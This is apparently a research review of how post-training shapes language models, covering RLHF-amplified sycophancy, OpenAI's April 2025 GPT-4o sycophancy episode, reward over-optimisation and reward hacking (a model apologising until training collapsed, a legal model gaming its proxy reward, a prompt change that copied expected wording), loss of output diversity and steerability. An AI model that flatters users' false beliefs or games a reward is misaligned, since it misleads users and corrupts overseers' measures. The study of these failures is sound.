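Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user into a large change in the model's behaviour.

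Suppose a daughter writes, "I think Mum can't get any help at home because she owns her house," and she is mistaken. The reference model agrees with her in 20% of its answers and corrects her in the rest. But 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with her, perhaps because it feels kinder. The Bradley-Terry reward is then higher for agreeing than for correcting her by log(55/45), or about 0.2. In the exact solution, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 23% at β = 1, to 65% at β = 0.1 and to 93% at β = 0.05.

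Real answers vary in quality, so agreeing answers don't all earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, for any given prompt, sycophancy increases exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

where both averages run over the reference model's answers. When β is large, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. When β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and a few very persuasive answers that agree with the user can be enough to increase sycophancy even if the average correction scores better.

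The link back to the raters also depends on an average, this time of the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, taken over pairs of such answers. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the average go against it. If raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average is slightly against agreement. A few excellent corrections in the data could thus outweigh a widespread mild bias.

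Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

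They then tested whether this predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

So the reward models favoured the truth on most questions, and optimising against them made the model more honest on those questions. The experiments include no raters, so they are much stronger evidence for how reward affects behaviour than for how raters affect reward. For the effect of raters, the paper relies on its mathematics and on a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness.

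Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 brings sycophancy back to 20% and leaves everything else as close as possible to ordinary RLHF. They did not test the correction, which requires a detector that can tell endorsement from politeness and developers who know which of a user's beliefs are false. Optimisation could also exploit the detector's mistakes.

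### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

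OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The trial measured roughly the same thing as the new reward, whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy that users liked.

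By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to act. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Changing the context was faster than replacing the model, but OpenAI relied on it only briefly. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode fits the account of Shapira and colleagues but doesn't prove it, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first post about the update, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. For example, a user who feels supported today may press thumbs-up for advice that she regrets in a month.

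### Optimising a flawed reward too far

Sycophancy can grow even when the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly, because people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers. Over-optimisation, by contrast, happens because the reward model learns from limited data and makes mistakes about what people prefer. Training then favours the answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

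Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

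The decline suggests that the proxy is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimisation turns up. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus ordinary random error, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a paper on reward models that update during training, gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

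Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far one can safely go depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true reward, which grows roughly as

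√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K passes log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data does raise the limit, but very slowly. By this formula, doubling the best possible improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

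Both studies use a "gold" model as the standard of truth, which makes the measurements affordable but hides the errors that people make. If the gold model gives flattery high scores, a more flattering response will count as an improvement.

A flawed reward doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. In other cases the true score can fall from the outset. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's proxy reward rose as it trained on legal questions, while its accuracy on 320 test questions dropped by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

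Replacing PPO does not remove over-optimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds it in RLHF, DPO and best-of-N selection, and reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, with smaller gains each time. Steering by context is also vulnerable if developers choose prompts by a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case from Wahi (2026) in which a change to a prompt raised a measure of "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had merely begun to copy the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

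### Several rewards, rubrics and written rules

Defenders of preference training can reply that it doesn't require a single, crude score. Developers could train separate reward models for separate values and weight them according to the situation. Tan and colleagues suggest that a user might select a mode or a system prompt might set the weights. If the reward model is given part of the hidden context, such as the fact that a family puts duty to parents first, it no longer has to average over families that don't.

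This helps only where someone supplies the context and the developer weights the rewards correctly. OpenAI was already combining several reward signals in April 2025, and it attributed the failure to a shift in the balance between them. Tan and colleagues regard context-dependent rewards as an intermediate solution, adequate for systems with limited tasks.

Rubrics replace the overall judgement with a list of criteria. For the question about the mother, the criteria might be that the answer finds out what she wants, mentions her legal rights and sets out the costs. This makes the reward easier to inspect, and it may limit over-optimisation if the criteria can distinguish an excellent answer from a merely good one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that most of the damage from over-optimisation comes from misjudging the best answers. In its theoretical model, a reward that ranks only the top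 10% of answers correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one once training has moved a moderate distance from the reference model. But a rubric can't settle disagreements about the criteria, and someone still has to decide how many points to give for independence.

Developers can also train a model on written principles. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that prohibitions are the most promising kind, because people can state and check "don't invent facts" far more easily than they can define a good answer. The paper reports no experiments. A rule against false statements would deal with the daughter's mistake about home help, which a rater might excuse out of kindness. But a model could obey every prohibition by writing nothing, and a rule against false statements doesn't determine whether it should recommend a care home. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity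 and tone may still need positive preferences.

Developers have to choose a default under all these methods, and they would still have to if they abandoned preference training. A base model's default comes from whatever people happened to write, and an SFT model's default comes from the contractors who wrote its examples. Zhi-Xuan's mixture of goals would preserve more of the variety in human writing, but for most purposes, choosing the goal, or an explicit compromise between several, is better than leaving it to chance.

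Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each kind of system agree on its standards, which could differ from one system to another. They also suggest giving more weight to raters whom a harmful answer would hurt most, since those raters often know more about the harm. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in a post archived by the Longterm Wiki that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

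## How much variety do post-trained models lose, and is RLHF the cause?

Post-trained models keep some variety, even though training on a single reward can in theory leave a model with one answer to each question. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a family of open models through post-training. The finished chat models kept a little over a third of the base model's variety in meaning, and most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before any preference training.

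Observations of a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF did much to spread the common belief that RLHF makes chatbots all sound alike.

### The model that preferred 97

In 2022 a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of odd behaviour from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there is no one answer to the question, often giving a single next token a probability above 99%. After janus rewrote the middle of a reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. The base model, davinci, gave widely varied replies.

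The fine-tuned model also favoured certain numbers. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97. With other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% for each number under an even spread. One prompt, which had the model imitate a Python interpreter running a program that picks the number, produced a fairly even spread, more even than davinci's. So the model could still produce varied numbers, though it no longer did so when asked an ordinary question.

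One way to try to restore variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities before it draws a token. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). janus found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference and that 1.9 soon produced word salad. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the favourite token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 others, all but a few of them nonsense at that point in the text, share the remaining 0.1% equally. At 1.4 the favourite still has 91%. At 1.9 it has 33% and the others share 67%, so the text becomes incoherent within a few words. The higher temperature makes the few sensible alternatives more likely, but it raises the probability of each nonsense token by the same factor.

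janus had assumed that RLHF was responsible, as had many others who discussed the model. Several credible sources then told janus otherwise, and the post now opens with a correction. According to a reply post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. Ratings still determined which texts the model learned from, but it had no reward to maximise.

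The reply post also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model's choice of number was not consistently less predictable than the fine-tuned models' choices. Another of janus's examples was also weak. text-davinci-002 had kept ending a comic story about an AI's lawyer with the narrator leaving, but the base model, davinci, did the same in six of ten attempts at a low temperature.

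The reply's explanation was that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its varied starting point, while plain SFT has no such penalty. This argument is weak at the values of β that developers commonly use, because they allow a great deal of narrowing. The post also acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the experiments, found more concentrated probabilities after RLHF.

A commenter objected that the experiments measured the spread of the next token, but a model can vary its wording freely and still end every story the same way. The commenter's example was an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The commenter had also spent hours trying and failing to get a usable Japanese-style poem from text-davinci-003, though text-davinci-002 had produced one easily.

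### The first controlled studies

Outsiders couldn't settle the question by studying OpenAI's models, because they didn't know how the company had trained them. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured a series of models from a controlled set-up at each step of the pipeline. They separated the spread of the next token from the variety of whole outputs, the distinction the commenter had asked for, and found that SFT and reward training affect the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues report that O'Mahony's team traced the collapse on creative tasks to the reward step.

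*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF with PPO reduced variety in summarisation. Summaries of the same text became more alike, and so did summaries of different texts, as if the model used one style for all of them. But the same study found no meaningful difference in variety when the task was to follow instructions, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out.

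Other researchers have blamed DPO for the loss of variety in storytelling and SFT for the loss in reasoning. Because their models, tasks and training data also differed, nobody could tell whether the training method or the data was responsible.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, suits this question because its developers released the training data and a copy of the model from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, consisting of a base model and three lines of models trained from it.

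The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its SFT data come from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

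Each version answered prompts from 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values, 16 times per prompt. A separate model then turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the lists for the same prompt. It is 0 when all 16 answers mean the same thing, and the base model averaged 0.32. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 sets.

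| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues also converted the distances into an effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers count as 1, two unrelated groups of eight identical answers count as 2, and 16 unrelated answers count as 16. This number fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. (It comes from the same distances, so it makes the loss easier to picture but doesn't confirm it independently.)

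On stories, the Think line's wording became more varied while its meaning became more uniform. Its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. That doesn't fit the theory's simplest prediction, that a model settles on a few wordings as well as a few views. Part of the rise is probably because the base model repeats itself at low temperatures. It scored 0.23 for wording at the experiment's temperature of 0.6, but 0.36 at its recommended temperature of 1.0.

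DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that remained after SFT on the Think line and more than a third on the Instruct line. Its effect on the Think line may look very small because SFT had left little variety to remove.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more variety than SFT on six of the 15 sets, all of them summaries, maths, code reasoning or factual questions. SFT removed far more than DPO on stories and contested values, where a single perspective would worry critics of RLHF most.

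| Task (Instruct line) | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested values (PRISM) | −65% | −11% | −1% | 22% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49% | −9% | −4% | 37% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20% | −53% | −1% | 26% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −8% | −48% | −12% | 33% |

The Instruct line's SFT figures need careful interpretation because its developers started from the Think line's SFT model, not the base model. That model had already lost 62% of its variety. A second round of SFT, on the broader data, reduced the average loss to 38%, but on contested values it only raised the score from 25% of the base model's to 35%. Much of the Instruct line's loss on these questions may therefore come from the Think data.

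### Why this is not a test of classic RLHF

Unlike classic RLHF, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage uses rewards that a program can check and has no KL penalty. DPO is the only preference-based stage in the experiment, and some of the Instruct line's preference pairs came from a GPT judge. The study therefore can't show how much variety PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences would have removed from the same starting point.

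The 93% of its variety that RL-Zero kept is also less impressive than it looks, because most of these models had not learned much, and a model that barely changes will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, those models solved 50% to 61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

One RL-Zero version, trained for longer on code, did change a great deal. It solved 66.5% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model, and its answers overall were slightly more varied than the base model's. But its working programs were more alike, scoring 0.07 for variety compared with 0.12 for the base model's few working programs.

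Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can also substantially reduce the variety of a model's outputs. On the Instruct line, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same problem in training that rewards only correct answers. The model ends up using only a few ways of solving a problem, and it becomes less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

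### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is harmless. To separate it from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six sets of tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If the loss came entirely from removing errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

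How much of the loss in variety remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was about 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a required format. It was 57% to 64% in maths and under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For MBPP, another programming set, the paper's text gives 38%, but its scores for the finished Think and Instruct models imply 65% and 62%.

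When a model's correct answers become less varied, a developer gains less from drawing many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, while the finished Think model stayed at about 93% because its answers were nearly all the same. Think was still far more accurate, so losing variety was worthwhile here. But variety helps when accuracy is equal. Two versions each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt, and taking the most common answer added 15 percentage points for the version with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other.

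On story prompts, which have no correct answer, quality rose but variety fell sharply. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. A judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept the base model's full variety and won about half of its comparisons with the base model.

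The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which may favor conventional prose, as human raters do. It also compared stories in pairs rather than reading all 16 together, so it couldn't detect that a model kept writing the same story. Human raters who compare two answers at a time can't detect this either.

Some of the measured loss of variety on stories and contested values may also reflect fewer bad answers. A base model often goes off topic, which increases the distance between its answers, and the researchers couldn't filter out bad answers on these tasks as they did in maths.

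Variety in meaning also differs from variety in opinion. Karouzos and colleagues used another program to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On contested values, the finished Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, even though the semantic score had fallen by 78%. The Instruct model's answers no longer contradicted one another more than they agreed. The measure can't distinguish a range of views from incoherence, so it is still unclear which views, if any, disappeared.

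### How chat models compare with people

Comparing a chat model with its base model shows what training changed, but not how varied answers should be. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead compared 20 leading models with human writers, using prompts that have many acceptable answers. The models produced significantly less variety than the writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones of the same family.

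*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the benchmark and explains how it works. One hand-picked set contains 100 prompts, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The benchmark sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups. To establish what counts as equivalent, the researchers annotated 1,100 pairs of answers. Another score combines variety with quality, based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p. At p = 0.8, this user reads five answers on average, whereas variety makes no difference to a user who reads only one.

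*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, since an opponent can exploit any pattern. Base models consistently did better than their fine-tuned versions, which became almost fully predictable in some game states. The fine-tuned models also tended to pick 7 when asked for a random number, and to produce pleasant writing at the expense of originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. The study compares whole post-training recipes, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

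Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) claimed more broadly in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from many families give much the same answers to open-ended requests and so threaten human creativity in the long run. In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, regrouped the answers in this example by what each compares time to, and also by several statistical methods. No method produced the two clusters. They also objected to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two pieces of advice about an ageing mother will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, however original they are. After allowing for this, they found that much of the original effect came from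 answering the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Post-trained models can also be more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by how often two answers to the same question match. If people split 60/40 between taking a mother in and choosing a care home, the answers of two people picked at random match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a model gives the majority answer 98% of the time, two of its answers match 96% of the time. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives a ratio of about 1.85. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

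Four small instruction-tuned models received questions from three large opinion surveys, together with a description of the respondent's demographic group. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to 1. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, while the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. A ratio of 1 doesn't make a model accurate, because a model that reversed the 60/40 split would also score 1.

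### The data that SFT copies

SFT trains a model to copy its examples, so the variety of those examples matters a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides the most direct evidence. It fine-tuned the same four models on real people's survey answers, and with more than about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of human variety on every survey. On programming problems, fine-tuning on human solutions reduced variety in the models that had too much and increased it in those that had too little.

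The paper also proves that the difference between the matching rates of model and population can't exceed

√KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's. SFT on enough answers from the population reduces this divergence, so a close enough fit has to reproduce the population's variety. With few examples, SFT can make matters worse. The fourth model, which began closest to human variety, reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

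In Olmo 3's Think line, by contrast, the examples came from only two models. Variety fell on every set of tasks at that stage, including those with almost no overlap with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the data largely determines when a model loses variety and how sharply. They recommend drawing SFT examples from several differently trained models. But the Think and Instruct lines also differ in their starting point and in whether they write out their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

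Karouzos and colleagues tested the second of these differences by making the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that variety did not return and conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but their results were mixed. On one set of summaries, the finished model's variety score rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose on the other two sets. The summaries became much worse, though, so some of the recovered variety may consist of errors. Removing the reasoning is also only one such change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety of answers, and *NoveltyBench* reports that asking a model for another answer, with its earlier ones still in the context, also helped.

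SFT removes much of the variety, but RLHF may still be partly responsible, because the SFT examples often come from models that have already been through preference training. The Instruct line's sources include GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, argues that developers have spread ChatGPT's narrowness in this way to models that never went through RLHF. The page offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible, since a model trained to copy uniform answers will produce them. Comparing SFT on a model's answers from before and after its preference training would settle the question, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

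The evidence so far is strongest for SFT on a narrow set of model-written answers as a cause of lost variety. DPO adds a substantial loss when some variety remains after SFT. Classic RLHF reduced variety in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study, but there is little direct evidence that it is the main cause of narrowing in current chat models.

### When lost variety is a harm

When a question has one right answer, a model that gives less varied replies mostly loses errors. If the daughter asks which benefits her mother can claim, 16 different replies would not help her.

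The loss matters more when people use many answers together. A researcher who simulates an opinion survey with a model whose ratio is 2 will find far more agreement than the population has. A game-playing model whose moves are predictable loses to any opponent who notices. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Generative AI mode collapse* says the problem persists because casual users see better answers, and the sameness shows only across a large collection.

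The loss of variety is harder to judge in advice on contested questions. If a million families ask about an ageing parent and nearly all get the same recommendation, the model may influence what a society regards as normal. But Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that fine-tuned models give longer answers that combine several of the views a base model would spread over many answers. Such an answer serves most families well even if they all receive it. The harm is greater when the shared answer recommends only one course, and greater still when a daughter who explains her family's values gets the same recommendation.

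## Does post-training also make a model harder to steer by context?

Post-training can make a model worse at adopting views and habits other than its defaults. In one set of experiments, models trained to take one side in disagreements over values almost stopped choosing the other side's answer, even when directly told to. Ordinary post-training seems to do much less damage. In May 2026, seven commercial models readily changed their political answers when a prompt described a different ideology.

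If the model changes its advice once the daughter explains her family's values, she can get around a narrow default by adding one sentence. If the advice stays the same, prompting can't make up for the variety that training removed. So the modest proposal for steering by context, which keeps preference training but settles contested decisions in the prompt, works only if the model stays steerable.

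The formula for the best RLHF model applies to each prompt separately, so in an idealised model, training on questions that name no values would not affect the answers to questions that do. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of question changes its answers to others. Only experiments can show how large that change is and whether it makes the model harder to steer by context.

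### Calling up a skill and overriding an expectation

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between using context to call up an existing skill, such as translation, and using it to override an expectation. The second is harder. Most sentences have only a few good translations, so a model can be confident in its answer once it has identified the task. But to predict a woman's next survey answer from twenty others in the prompt, it has to start by allowing for many kinds of person and then shift probability between them as it reads.

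A narrow default could make this harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman favours either taking parents in or care homes, and that each of her earlier answers is three times as likely to come from someone who favours care homes as from someone who favours taking parents in. Three such answers multiply the odds that she favours care homes by 27. A model that started with a 40% chance that she favours care homes ends at 95%. A model that started at 2%, roughly what RLHF leaves of a 40% minority at β = 0.1, ends at about a third and still wrongly predicts that she favours taking parents in. If the minority was 20% before RLHF, the model needs 13 such answers before it gives care homes the higher probability.

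Sorensen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning creates strong expectations of this kind. They also suggest that developers may train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. They leave it to later work to determine which explanation is right.

### Base and chat models on Spectrum Suite

To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks ask a model to predict one person's survey answers, ratings or preferences between chatbot replies. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form, or of random draws from a distribution the model has to infer. Each prompt describes the task and gives as many examples as fit into 1,024 tokens. The test scores how well the model predicts each output from the ones before it.

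The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The instruction-tuned versions are the chat models that the developers released after all their post-training. For these, the researchers tried three prompt formats and kept the best result. They ran the same test on eight sets of tasks that measure general capability. For tasks with free-text answers, the measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text.

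| Test | Comparisons | Worse after instruction tuning | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Suite, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Spectrum Suite, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General capability, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The paper's counts for the two accuracy tests add up to one fewer than its totals.) Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot replies a person prefers, a task close to what developers train chat models on. So instruction tuning left the models able to use examples that call up a skill, but often made them worse at using examples that should override an expectation.

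The counts don't show how large the changes were, and some were small. On five multiple-choice tasks held back for testing, accuracy averaged 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the instruction-tuned ones. Confidence changed far more. On one of these tasks, which uses individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the instruction-tuned Gemma predicted the person's answer correctly 40.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base version. But it was far too sure of its guesses. Its loss implies that it typically gave the actual answer a probability of less than 2%, compared with about 22% for the base version.

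Overconfidence does little harm when a user needs only the most likely answer. It does more harm when a researcher is simulating a survey, or when an assistant should ask what someone wants before acting on a guess. The damage also varied by developer. On multiple-choice tasks, loss rose after post-training in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but in only 11 of 25 for Llama.

A prompt can also describe a population and include a question to which its members would give different answers. In 20 of 21 comparisons using such prompts, the instruction-tuned model's probabilities were further from the true distribution of answers than the base model's. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this largely to the instruction-tuned models' tendency to put most of their probability on one answer.

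These comparisons treat each developer's post-training as a whole, so they can't show whether SFT, preference training or training on checkable tasks is responsible. The prompts were also short, with room for only two examples in some tasks. A longer prompt with more examples might overcome an expectation that two can't.

### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could trace its effects. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. The questions cover the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite ends of a dimension. For example, in a question about planning a trip, the choice is between fixing the itinerary in advance and leaving it open.

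For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. To increase the pressure, they trained for longer or, with DPO and RLHF, lowered β. They kept all the questions about work and family for testing, along with a third of the rest.

They tested each copy with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt named no values and measured the default. A steering prompt described one end of the dimension, such as putting individual autonomy first, and instructed the model to answer accordingly even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A recognition prompt gave the same description and asked which of the two actions expressed it. They counted a question as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model answered the corresponding prompt correctly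 for both ends of the dimension.

The table shows Llama 3.1's averages on test questions. The last column gives the results of a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
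| Model recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training steps. It fell just as far on questions about work and family, topics absent from the training data, so the model had learned to favour one side of a value whatever the subject.

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A judge model rated how far each answer took the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. For instructions to take the side that training opposed, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So a model that almost never chose the other side's option could still argue for that side. A chatbot user would therefore notice a smaller loss than the multiple-choice figures show, especially since all the training had used multiple-choice questions too.

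The DPO results show that a model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. GPT-4.1 mini ended up with an almost completely one-sided default at every β the researchers tried. At β = 2 it still followed both sides on more than 80% of questions, while at β = 0.05 it did so on fewer than 25%. A developer who wants a firm default may therefore be able to keep most of a model's steerability by training more gently, with a higher β.

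The evidence on RLHF is harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every β, and fell faster when β was small. In free text, the drop depended on the length of training rather than on β, and the models with the smallest β ended up among the most steerable. Many RLHF models had become unlikely to give either of the two answer letters. At β = 0.1, they put only 13% of their probability on the two together, so the multiple-choice test compared two answers the models would seldom have given.

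### Failing to recognise a view, or refusing to give it

A model that doesn't follow a steering prompt may be unable to identify the answer that fits the requested view, or it may identify that answer but still give its trained one. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the fitting answer. On a smaller set, it identified the answer but didn't give it when told to.

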